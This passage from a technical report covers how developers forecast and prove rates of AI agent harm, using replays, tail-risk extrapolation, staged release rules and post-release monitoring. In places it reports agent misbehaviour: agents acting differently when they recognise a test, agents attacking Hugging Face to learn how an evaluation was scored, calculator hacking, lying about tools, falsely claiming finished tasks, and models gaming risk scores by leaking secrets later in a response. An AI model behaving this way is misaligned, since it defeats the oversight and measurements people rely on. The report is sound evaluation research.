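Deployment simulation measures misbehaviour per turn, so its rates need converting before they can be compared with a limit per task or per action. Suppose the illustrative service's tasks average four turns. At 200,000 tasks a month, a rate of 5 losses per 100,000 turns would mean 40 losses a month, which is 20 per 100,000 tasks or 40 per 100,000 consequential actions. Comparing the per-turn rate directly with a per-action limit would therefore understate the risk eightfold.

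The simulation also stops after one turn, so no user reacts to what the new model does. The old model wrote the previous responses, so the new model doesn't have to continue from its own earlier mistakes. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates. This is plausible for chat, where a single answer often contains the whole problem.

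Prediction from replays is less convincing for agents. An agent might mistake a live database for a test copy in one turn and delete its records three turns later. A replay that starts before the mistake would end too soon to include the deletion. One that starts just before the deletion would continue from the old agent's work, which may not contain the mistake.

### Simulating the agent's tools

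A single turn of agent work can contain hundreds of tool calls, and the results depend on files and services that have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased agent repeat the work on live systems could cause the harm the developer is trying to predict. OpenAI therefore replayed about 120,000 sessions in which its employees had used Codex, with a second language model simulating the tools' responses.

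The second model had a record of the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. For some commands, it could run the code in an isolated copy instead of guessing the result. A judge based on GPT-5.4 saw a real and a simulated version of each turn and had to pick the real one. The simulation fooled the judge 11.6 per cent of the time without the extra information. This rose to 49.5 per cent with all of it, so the judge was doing no better than chance.

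When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, its rates of misbehaviour were close to those in the real ones. OpenAI describes the match as just about within the error bars. Williams and colleagues also forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but did not check this against GPT-5.5's real use.

These results are encouraging for predicting breaches, which are visible in what the agent tries to do. Losses are harder to predict, because a model that simulates the result of a deletion may have no information about whether the customer had a recent backup. The record of the original session is also less useful when the new agent takes a very different path, which is when new kinds of harm are most likely. In addition, the judge and the simulator were both based on GPT-5.4, so they could make the same mistakes about how a tool behaves.

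### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026) tested whether old public conversations could be used instead. Sheahan and Carroll used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had free access to ChatGPT and agreed to publication. They replayed about 100,000 of these with five OpenAI models and compared the results with real ChatGPT use in 19 categories.

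The error was less than about 11-fold for 95 per cent of the predictions. In a similar comparison with three of the models, Williams and colleagues found an average error of 2.44-fold for WildChat and 1.75-fold for recent private conversations. The WildChat conversations reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at close to its real rate, even though they were older than the model.

In the six categories closest to agent work, such as lying about tools and claiming to have finished a task, prediction errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3 per cent contain only a greeting. An auditor could use WildChat to roughly estimate a chatbot's behaviour, but would need public records of real agent sessions to do the same for agents.

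### Harm too rare to appear in a test

OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Many severe events may be rarer than that. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) proposes a way to forecast such events from a test in which no harm occurs.

A model can respond differently each time it gets the same prompt. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate the probability, p, that each test prompt would produce the harmful behaviour. They convert this into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. For the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score often falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises:

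log(share of prompts scoring above s) = a × s + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Extending the line then gives the score that one prompt in n should exceed:

s(n) = −(log n + b) ÷ a

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts. The tenth riskiest, which represents about 1 prompt in 100, has a one-in-a-million chance of producing harm. The riskiest has a chance of 1 in 10,000. A line through just these two points gives the following forecast:

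| Rarity of the prompt | Chance that it produces harm | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

If the line holds, the average chance of harm is about 1.3 in a million per prompt. More than 90 per cent of this comes from prompts riskier than any in the test.

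Jones and colleagues tried the method on prompts asking for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 900 prompts to forecast the risk of the riskiest prompt among 90,000, and 86 per cent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten. They also forecast how often prompts would exceed a given level of risk, which is closer to an event rate, and were typically wrong by a factor of about six. These forecasts are accurate enough to warn of a serious problem, but not to distinguish 1 severe event per 100,000 actions from 4.

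The extrapolation fails if the line bends or if the riskiest kind of prompt is missing from the test. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to toxic prompts from WildChat and measured the chance that a response would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast was about 60 times too low.

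They suggest training the model so that its riskiest responses follow the line. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error of the forecast about 60-fold. But as they acknowledge, a model may learn to lower its risk scores without becoming safer. It might, for instance, reveal the password later in its response, where the score doesn't count it. When they sampled longer responses in one version of the game, they found no leaks.

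Another approach is to extrapolate less far. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the risk of each query in a test set and uses the results to forecast the worst risk among unseen queries. It was tested by using 30 per cent of 7,725 queries to forecast the worst risk among the other 70 per cent, a set only about twice as large. This is easier than a hundredfold extrapolation but less useful to a developer expecting millions of queries.

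In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) break a rare event into a series of more common ones. To study extremely long responses, they might take the prompts that produced the longest tenth of responses, search among similar prompts for those that produce the longest tenth again, and repeat. Three steps reach an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Their prompts come from an artificial distribution, and the probabilities changed substantially when they used a different one. They therefore describe their results as reference measures for comparing models and warn against treating them as deployment rates.

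### When the agent recognises the test

All these forecasts assume that an agent behaves the same way in a test as in real use. If it is more careful when it recognises a test, the measured chance of harm is too low. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether records of its own earlier work came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of conventional test runs as tests, but 5.38 per cent of real conversations. The obvious clues included exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py".

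Replayed conversations were much harder to identify as tests. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1 per cent of them as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations. This strongly supports building tests from real work, although a later model might detect clues that GPT-5.2 did not, such as earlier responses that it would not have written.

Recognising a test doesn't always make an agent safer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were in an evaluation and apparently wanted to find out how it was scored. An agent repairing a customer's website would have no such motive. A developer therefore can't correct for test recognition by raising every measured rate.

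A model may also have read about a public incident during training. ROGUE-AI tested for this by showing three models the opening of each of its 108 rebuilt incidents, and the models identified only 12. Those 12 led to harm about as often as the rest, so memory of the original reports probably had little effect on the results.

### New uses that old traffic lacks

A replay can include only the kinds of work that people gave the old model. If the illustrative service lets its agents make payments for the first time, none of its past sessions will contain a payment. The service could test payments separately, but it would still have to guess how many payments customers will request.

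Better agents can also change the mix of existing work, because customers trust them with harder tasks. An agent that handles every situation more safely than its predecessor could still have a higher loss rate if customers started using it on their most fragile systems.

Misbehaviour rates can shift even when the model and its features change little. Williams and colleagues found that the rate for a typical category varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Some of this variation may come from OpenAI changing the model's instructions during deployment. Williams and colleagues suggest using only the most recent conversations, and caution that their results don't show how well the method would work for a model with a major new ability.

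### Attackers choose the situation

Using an average rate also assumes that an agent's bad handling of a dangerous situation doesn't make that situation more common. Attackers violate this assumption because they look for an input that works and then reuse it. Suppose 1 message in 10 million would make the illustrative service's agents send out a customer's private data. At 800,000 turns a month, ordinary users would send such a message about once a year. An attacker who discovered it could try it on all 500 customers in a day.

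Past incidents don't show how often attacks will happen either. In ROGUE-AI's collection, 62 of the 72 incidents that caused harm in real use had no attacker, while 88 of the 89 that researchers demonstrated had one. Attacks may be rare in practice because few agents yet control anything worth stealing. If so, attacks will become more common as agents gain access to money and private data.

A developer should therefore report resistance to attack separately, as the chance that an attacker succeeds with a stated number of attempts, amount of time and money, and knowledge of the system. An attack with a 1 in 1,000 chance of working on each independent attempt is almost certain to work at least once in 5,000 attempts.

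Jones and colleagues used a fixed budget in this way to compare two models that write attack prompts. One model was better, but each of its prompts cost 10 to 100 times as much. Their forecasts were right about which model would find the more effective attack 63 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for always choosing the model that won more often. Their main forecasts don't cover attackers who adapt after failed attempts.

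*Replication of Agentic Security Events* tested defences such as spending caps and lists of permitted actions. Across the five models, agents caused harm in about 4 per cent of sessions with these defences in place, and in about 28 per cent in variants of the incidents designed to get around them. The variants covered only some of the incidents, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that testing with a fixed list of attacks can make a defence look much stronger than it is.

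For the example service, three security specialists might have 200 hours and full knowledge of the agents' instructions to try to make an agent delete a customer's data. If they succeeded in 20 hours, the operator should tighten the service's permissions before release, even if the forecast for ordinary work was well within the target.

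## How much operation proves a target, and how to gather it in stages

A forecast made before release can be off by a factor of twenty, so the illustrative service can show that its agents meet their target only by counting severe events in real work. The target is 1 severe event per 100,000 consequential actions, a quarter of the engineers' rate. Even if no severe events occur, it takes months to prove that the agents meet the target. If the service starts cautiously, with a small share of its traffic, the proof could take decades.

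### A record with no events

Suppose an agent's true rate is r severe events per action and its actions are independent. The chance that it completes n actions without a severe event is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−rn) when r is small. The developer needs n to be large enough that an agent exactly at the limit would have only a 5 per cent chance of a clean record:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = −ln 0.05 ÷ r, or about 3 ÷ r

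For the service's target, that is 300,000 consequential actions, or three months of full traffic. If none of them causes a severe event, the rate is below the target with 95 per cent confidence. This means that an agent that missed the target would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of completing them all without a severe event, not that the agent has a 95 per cent chance of being safe enough.

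Any severe event makes the test longer:

| Severe events seen | Actions needed for 95% confidence | Months of full traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 474,000 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 630,000 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 775,000 | 7.8 |
| 5 | 1,050,000 | 10.5 |

As with cars, a test that allows no severe events would fail most agents with half the permitted rate, so a longer test that allows some is fairer. If the service ran 1.94 million actions and allowed up to 12 severe events, an agent at the permitted rate would still pass only 5 per cent of the time, but one at half that rate would pass about 82 per cent of the time. That test would take more than 19 months.

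### How low a rate can testing prove?

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applies the same reasoning to cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so automated vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so showing that the injury rate is no higher would take 3.9 million miles without an injury, which the same cars could drive in two months.

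Aerospace engineers had faced this problem two decades earlier. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered software that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that if an observer knows only that a program has run for a time t without failing, the chance that it runs for a further time s without failing is t ÷ (t + s). After three months without a failure, the illustrative service would therefore have a 50 per cent chance of running for three more without one, and a 25 per cent chance of running for nine more. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin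 (2025) expressed some disappointment that Kalra and Paddock cite neither of these papers.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its strictest safety level, but recognises that extremely high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

The service's target is much easier to prove, because 1 in 100,000 is a modest rate and the agents take 100,000 consequential actions a month. Agents may also qualify for an exception that Butler and Finelli allow for systems that rarely receive inputs and can be tested much faster than real time. A system with one input a month could be shown to meet their aerospace standard after 16 days of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly suggests that developers may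 be able to test a complete system sufficiently if they can automate the tests or simulate its surroundings realistically.

A developer can run thousands of copies of an agent on recorded work, but Butler and Finelli caution that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. Graders still have to determine whether each of 300,000 simulated actions would have done severe harm, and they make mistakes.

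### A fixed target, or a comparison with people

A developer might want to prove that its agents meet a fixed target, that they are safer than people (superiority), or that they are at most slightly more dangerous than people (non-inferiority). Proving these claims can take very different amounts of operation.

Kalra and Paddock calculated the cost of superiority for cars whose true death rate is 20 per cent below the human one:

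n = λ × [(1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (h − λ)]²

Here λ is the machine's true rate and h is the human rate. The 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring the machine safer to 5 per cent, and the 0.842 gives the machine an 80 per cent chance of passing. The answer is about 11 billion miles. Leaving out the 0.842 reduces it to 5 billion, but then a car that is 20 per cent safer has only a 50 per cent chance of passing.

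The engineers in the illustrative service cause 4 severe events per 100,000 actions. If the agents' true rate were 20 per cent lower, at 3.2, proving that it was lower would take about 3.1 million actions, or two and a half years of operation.

Non-inferiority would be quicker to prove. Kalra and Paddock mention it as an option if people agreed to accept cars that were probably better than human drivers but might be slightly worse. If the service allowed a margin of 25 per cent, it would have to show only that the agents' rate is below 5, which would take the same agents about 610,000 actions. The test needs fewer actions because it proves less: an agent with a rate of 4.9 would count as non-inferior while causing more harm than the engineers. In setting the margin, the service decides how much extra harm to risk, so it should do this before it sees any data.

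For agents that are much safer than people, proving that they are safer takes less operation than proving that they meet a strict target. Suppose the agents' true rate is 1 severe event per 100,000 actions. Passing a test that allows at most 3 severe events in 194,000 actions would show that they are safer than the engineers, and they would pass it 87 per cent of the time. They would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing a test of whether their rate is below 1 per 100,000, because their true rate is equal to that limit.

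These calculations treat the human rate as known, but Kalra and Paddock point out that it is uncertain, because one year's deaths give only an estimate of the underlying rate, many injuries go unreported, and driving keeps getting safer. American road deaths fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013.

The illustrative human baseline of 4 severe events per 100,000 actions comes from 12 events in 300,000 actions. If that rate were exact, agents could cause up to 6 severe events in 300,000 actions and still be demonstrably safer than humans. A test that treats both the human and agent counts as uncertain allows only 4 events. It also raises the number of actions needed to show that agents with no severe events are safer, from 75,000 to about 85,000.

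Running the agents for longer can't remove the uncertainty in the human data. By the same standard of proof, the 12 events in that data are compatible with a true human rate as low as 2.3 per 100,000. Showing that agents with a true rate of 3.2 are safer than the engineers would therefore take more records of human work, even if the agents ran for decades.

### The cost of dependence

Because actions in the same run are rarely independent, they provide less evidence than the same number of actions in separate runs. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. If actions come in clusters of size m and any two actions in a cluster have a correlation of ρ, then:

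effective number of actions = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Suppose each run contains 300 consequential actions with a correlation of 0.01. If one action in a run causes a severe event, each other action in that run has about a 1 in 100 chance of causing one too, compared with the usual 1 in 100,000. The divisor is 1 + 299 × 0.01, or 3.99, so 300,000 actions provide as much information as about 75,000 independent ones. If none of them causes a severe event, that shows only that the agents' rate is below 4 per 100,000, which is the engineers' rate. Proving the target would take 1.2 million actions, or a year of full traffic.

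The formula describes the variance of an average, so it only roughly indicates the chance of seeing no events. In the beta-binomial model, a common way to describe clustered events, the same correlation would leave the equivalent of about 138,000 independent actions. Under either calculation, the service would not have enough operation to prove its target.

A record with no severe events can't show how such events cluster. The service has to estimate their correlation from more frequent problems, such as breaches or ordinary losses.

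### Combining earlier evidence with a clean record

Developers can use Bayesian statistics to take account of what they already know about an agent before release from replays, inspections and the permission system. They first state how likely each possible event rate is (the prior), then update those probabilities as the agent works. But few people could justify a probability for every possible rate, and when severe events are rare, the result depends heavily on the exact prior they choose.

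Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less of the developer, who makes only one limited statement, such as being 90 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than some ambitious goal. The method then calculates the lowest confidence given by any prior that fits the statement. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced the idea, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied it to automated vehicles.

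With a clean record of n actions, the lowest confidence that the rate is within the required limit p is:

confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Here ε is the ambitious goal and θ is the developer's initial confidence that the agent meets it. In this worst case, an agent that meets the goal only just meets it, and an agent that misses the goal is only just over the required limit, where a clean record is hardest to distinguish from luck.

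Zhao and colleagues compared the results with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. If the developer starts with 90 per cent confidence that its cars are a hundred times as safe as human drivers, 69 million miles without a death are enough to show that they are at least as safe as humans. With 10 per cent initial confidence, showing this takes 476 million miles.

For the illustrative service, suppose the ambitious goal is 0.1 severe events per 100,000 actions, ten times better than the target:

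| Initial confidence that the rate is at most 0.1 per 100,000 | Clean actions needed to be 95% confident that the target is met |
|---|---|
| 90% | 83,000 |
| 50% | 327,000 |
| 10% | 571,000 |

Strong evidence before release would cut the test from three months to about three and a half weeks, but a single severe event would undo the gain. If the developer rules out rates below 1 in 10 million actions, it would need about 540,000 actions after such an event, even with 90 per cent initial confidence. If it allows for rates as low as 1 in 10 billion, it would need 1.2 million. After an event, the worst case is that any agent that meets the goal is almost perfect, which makes it hard to believe that this agent meets it.

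The initial confidence therefore needs solid support. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it partly on how often similar systems that passed similar checks proved safe. In cars, a simple emergency-stop system that engineers can verify separately may justify high confidence. A permission system that makes it impossible for agents to delete backups might justify it for one kind of loss. For most other losses, nobody has a long enough record of agents that passed their tests and then performed well, so initial confidence of 90 per cent would be hard to defend.

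Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extended the method to cases where the developer doubts that actions are independent. They found that assuming independence is sometimes harmless but can make a claim too optimistic. If initial confidence is too low, a long clean record can reduce it. In some cases, a few failures give more confidence than none. A likely reason is that a clean record may only mean that a burst of failures hasn't started yet, while isolated failures suggest that failures don't come in bursts.

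### When the agent changes

These totals assume that the agent stays the same throughout the test. Koopman (2025) lists software updates first among the reasons to distrust accumulated mileage, because each update may invalidate earlier experience (*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message in the same discussion as Ladkin's). If the illustrative service updated its agents every week, each version would complete about 23,000 consequential actions. A week with no severe events would show only that the version's rate was below 13 per 100,000 actions.

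Fixing a fault is also a change. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command-and-control system whose engineers repaired it after each failure. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total running time grew nearly twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, because the most troublesome faults had shown up first. They also warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much worse it could make the software.

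Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of the evidence from one version can count towards the next. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million clean miles it needed. If the developer is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. It needs about 19 million if the developer is 99 per cent confident, and 170 million if the developer is 80 per cent confident.

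Under the same formula, if an old version of the illustrative agents had completed 83,000 clean actions and the developer were 99 per cent confident that the new version was no worse, the new version would need about 24,000 clean actions, or a week of full traffic. At 80 per cent confidence, it would need 219,000. This is more than the old version needed, because the developer had strong independent reasons to trust the old version but has only a weaker belief that the new one is no worse.

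A developer might base this belief on its record with earlier updates. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for an observer with no other information. After n successes in n attempts, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). If the last four updates had all been no worse, the chance for the next would be 83 per cent. Reaching 99 per cent would take 98 successful updates in a row.

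The service can keep more of its evidence after some changes than after others. If it removes a permission, its evidence about the remaining actions should mostly still apply. If it rewords an instruction, it can replay recent work with both versions and check whether the agents propose different consequential actions. A new model or a new tool can change behaviour in ways that a replay doesn't reveal, so the count should start again.

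A service's operator may not know that the system has changed. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications depend on another company's model, which that company may update without notice. An operator who wants to accumulate evidence should have a contract that keeps the model version fixed, and should treat any unannounced change as a new version.

### What the early stages can prove

At 1 per cent of its traffic, the illustrative service would complete 1,000 consequential actions a month and take 25 years to reach 300,000. A cautious start can therefore reveal that an agent is extremely dangerous but can't prove that it meets the target, so the service's operators have to learn as much as possible from other evidence.

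Replaying old work is the cheapest source of evidence. It can cover hundreds of thousands of actions in days and show what the agents try to do, but not how much their actions would harm real customers.

Next, the agents can work on live requests but only propose consequential actions, which engineers check and carry out. This tests the agents on current work with little risk of harm. If engineers checked 10,000 proposals and found none that would have caused a severe event, the rate of such proposals would probably be below 30 per 100,000. But at five minutes each, checking 10,000 proposals would keep about five engineers busy for a month, and checking the full monthly traffic would take more than 50. Engineers may also start approving proposals without reading them properly. And because they stop the harmful ones, this stage can't show what the agents would have done next.

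The service can then let agents carry out actions it can undo, such as changing a database after backing it up and testing the backup. This shows how often the agents make harmful changes and whether the service detects and reverses them in time. It can't show how agents handle messages to customers, because the service can't unsend them.

Near misses, such as a harmful deletion that the permission system blocks, are useful at every stage because they are more common than losses. If 1 in 50 near misses would otherwise become a severe event, the target corresponds to 50 near misses per 100,000 actions. A run of 6,000 actions without a near miss would show that the rate is below that, and would take about 18 days at a tenth of full traffic. But the calculation depends on the 1 in 50 figure, which no one can check without observing some severe events.

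Near misses are also hard to recognise. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, describes a driving study in which sensor data often failed to distinguish near-crashes from a safe manoeuvre called a flying pass. In a flying pass, a driver approaches a queue at speed and then swerves into an empty turning lane. To tell the two apart, researchers had to watch videos of the drivers' faces for signs of alarm. Similarly, an agent's log may record a blocked deletion but not whether the deletion would have harmed anyone.

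### Releasing before the proof is complete

A developer can't prove that the agents meet the target without releasing them, but needs that proof to justify a full release. For this situation, Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, propose a "positive trust balance", which allows a release when there is good reason to expect that the system will be safe enough, even if the uncertainty is still too large to confirm it. The developer must also commit to reducing that uncertainty after release.

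Their approach has four parts. The developer tests the system as far as practical and follows established engineering practice. After release, it monitors operation closely and responds to every incident, including near misses, rather than waiting for several serious crashes to reveal a trend. It also needs a strong safety culture, so that it doesn't release a poor system expecting to fix it later.

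Koopman and Wagner illustrate the remaining uncertainty with a developer that has collected 100 million miles of road data. A hazard that arises on average once in 100 million miles has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in those data. There may be many hazards that rare, and together they could cause deaths much more often than the developer expects.

The proposal is realistic, but it depends heavily on trust in the developer. Koopman and Wagner don't specify how much uncertainty is too much, and an outsider can't easily measure safety culture. People who never agreed to take part also bear some of the risk while the developer learns. A published limit on the harm allowed at each stage would make the commitment easier to check.

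### A staged release rule

The illustrative service could adopt the following rule before releasing a new version:

| Stage | What the agents do | Consequential actions | Upper limit if there are no severe events, per 100,000 | Stop if there are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Repeat old work with simulated tools | 300,000 | 1, in simulation only | More predicted severe events than the target allows |
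| Proposals | Propose actions for engineers to check and carry out | 10,000 | 30, for proposals | 2 proposals that would have caused a severe event |
| Reversible actions | Change live software and databases, with tested backups | 15,000 | 20 | 2 changes that would have been severe without the backup |
| A tenth of traffic | Carry out all permitted actions for three months | 30,000 | 10 | 2 severe events |
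| Half of traffic | The same, for three months | 150,000 | 2 | 4 severe events |
| All traffic | The same, without a time limit | 100,000 a month | Falls as actions accumulate | 5 severe events in one month |

The first stage with full permissions is too small to show whether the agents are as safe as engineers. Its stopping limit would halt agents that exactly met the target about 4 per cent of the time, and agents as harmful as engineers only 34 per cent of the time. But if the true rate were 21 times the target, as in the worst forecast error for ChatGPT, the limit would almost certainly stop the release, typically after about a month. At that rate, starting at full traffic would cause 21 severe events in that month.

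The next stage is more informative because agents on target would reach its limit about 7 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for agents as harmful as engineers.

When the agents reach a limit, the service should withdraw the version and return to the last one that completed the same stage. It needs to keep the earlier version available, which may be difficult if another company runs the model. If a single severe event occurs before the limit is reached, the service should suspend the type of action that caused it until engineers understand why it happened. After a confirmed break-in to an outsider's system, it should stop every agent on that version. If logging or monitoring fails, it should stop consequential actions, because it would be adding exposure without being able to detect harm. After any unapproved change to the model or tools, the agents should go back to only proposing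 actions.

Some losses surface late, and the service should count them against the stage in which the agent acted, even if a later stage has begun. Rolling back a version doesn't repair what it has already done, so someone has to check that version's other actions for the same fault.

### Why repeated looks need correction

Suppose the service plans to claim success after 300,000 actions without a severe event. One occurs, so the service continues to 474,000 actions and claims success there, as the table of few-event results seems to allow. Each claim looks valid on its own, but an agent exactly at the limit now has two chances to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from 5 to 7.6 per cent. Further chances at 630,000 and 775,000 actions raise it to about 11 per cent. If the service could extend the test indefinitely, an agent at the limit would eventually pass.

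A simple correction is to divide the permitted 5 per cent among the planned looks. With two looks at 2.5 per cent each, the service could claim success after 369,000 actions with no severe events or after 557,000 with at most one. Under the staged rule, it would reach these totals about 8 and 10 months after the agents first received full permissions. It would need roughly four times as many actions if they were as strongly correlated as in the earlier example.

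Each check against a stopping limit is another chance to stop a safe agent by bad luck. Frequent checks don't make an unsafe agent more likely to pass, because they can only end the release. If the limit at full traffic were 4 severe events in a month, agents exactly on target would reach it in about 21 per cent of years. With a limit of 5, they would reach it in 4 per cent of years, while agents as harmful as engineers would still have a 75 per cent chance of reaching it within three months.

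### Monitoring after release

Once agents handle all the traffic, the number of harmful events can rise even if the agents are becoming safer. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to tell whether such a rise comes from greater use or greater danger.

Their framework begins with a precise question about who is at risk, what exposes them, which events count and over what period. The illustrative service might ask, "Among databases that agents are allowed to change, how many suffer permanent data loss each quarter?" Analysts then estimate the trend in exposure separately from the trend in harm per unit of exposure. The two trends together place the risk in one of four categories:

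| Category | Exposure | Harm per unit of exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Stable or rising | Rising | Urgent attention |
| Mitigating | Rising | Stable or falling | Close monitoring |
| Concentrating | Falling | Stable or rising | Targeted measures |
| Receding | Stable or falling | Falling | Continue the present strategy |

If the data are too poor to show either trend, the analyst does not classify the risk. Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to absolute figures because a constant bias, such as a fixed share of unreported incidents, affects both periods equally.

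Reporting can change abruptly, however. One study searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports, for conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. It found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but its estimate of the number of cases behind those entries rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Three of the 2025 entries were composites covering many people, including one based on a statement from OpenAI about its users. A single company's disclosure can therefore affect the count far more than any change in how chatbots behave.

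An operator with good logs can avoid much of this uncertainty. Suppose the illustrative service has 60 realised losses in 300,000 consequential actions one quarter and 120 in 900,000 the next. The rate falls from 20 to 13.3 per 100,000, and if the losses are independent, a fall this large would occur by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. The framework would classify the risk as mitigating. But the number of losses doubled, so the service could still have exceeded its cap on total harm. The rate might also have fallen because routine messages made up a larger share of the actions.

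Severe events are too rare for quarterly trends to be reliable. If the count rose from 3 to 6 between quarters while exposure tripled, the observed rate would have fallen by a third, but there would be a 40 per cent chance of a result at least that good even if the true rate hadn't changed.

### What operators would have to log and report

Current law requires companies to report little of this information. Under the EU AI Act, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and providers of high-risk systems must report them to national authorities once those rules apply. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has to combine or publish these reports. California's law and New York's law, which takes effect in 2027, cover only a few frontier developers and mainly concern catastrophes, security breaches and loss of control. A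 company whose agent deleted a customer's database would probably not have to report it under any of these laws.

To support the calculations above, an operator would need to keep the following records:

| Record | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| Every consequential action, with its type and permission | To measure exposure |
| The version of the model, instructions and tools | To decide which earlier evidence still applies |
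| The run, the customer and any shared update | To estimate how strongly events are correlated |
| Every loss and near miss, with its severity, victim and dates of action and discovery | To calculate rates and correct for late discoveries |
| The share of work checked, and how many known harmful cases the checks miss | To tell safer agents from weaker detection |
| The same counts for engineers doing comparable work | To keep the human baseline up to date |

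Outsiders could calculate the rates from quarterly totals for each version and type of action, so the operator would not have to publish customers' data. An auditor could check a sample of the underlying logs. The report should also list every stopping limit the agents reached and every change in the counting rules.

The operator's record should include versions it has withdrawn. Suppose the operator releases four versions in a year, each of which completes 75,000 actions, and withdraws three, each after a severe event. If it reports only on the fourth, which had no severe events, customers will see a clean record, although its agents caused at least 3 severe events in 300,000 actions.
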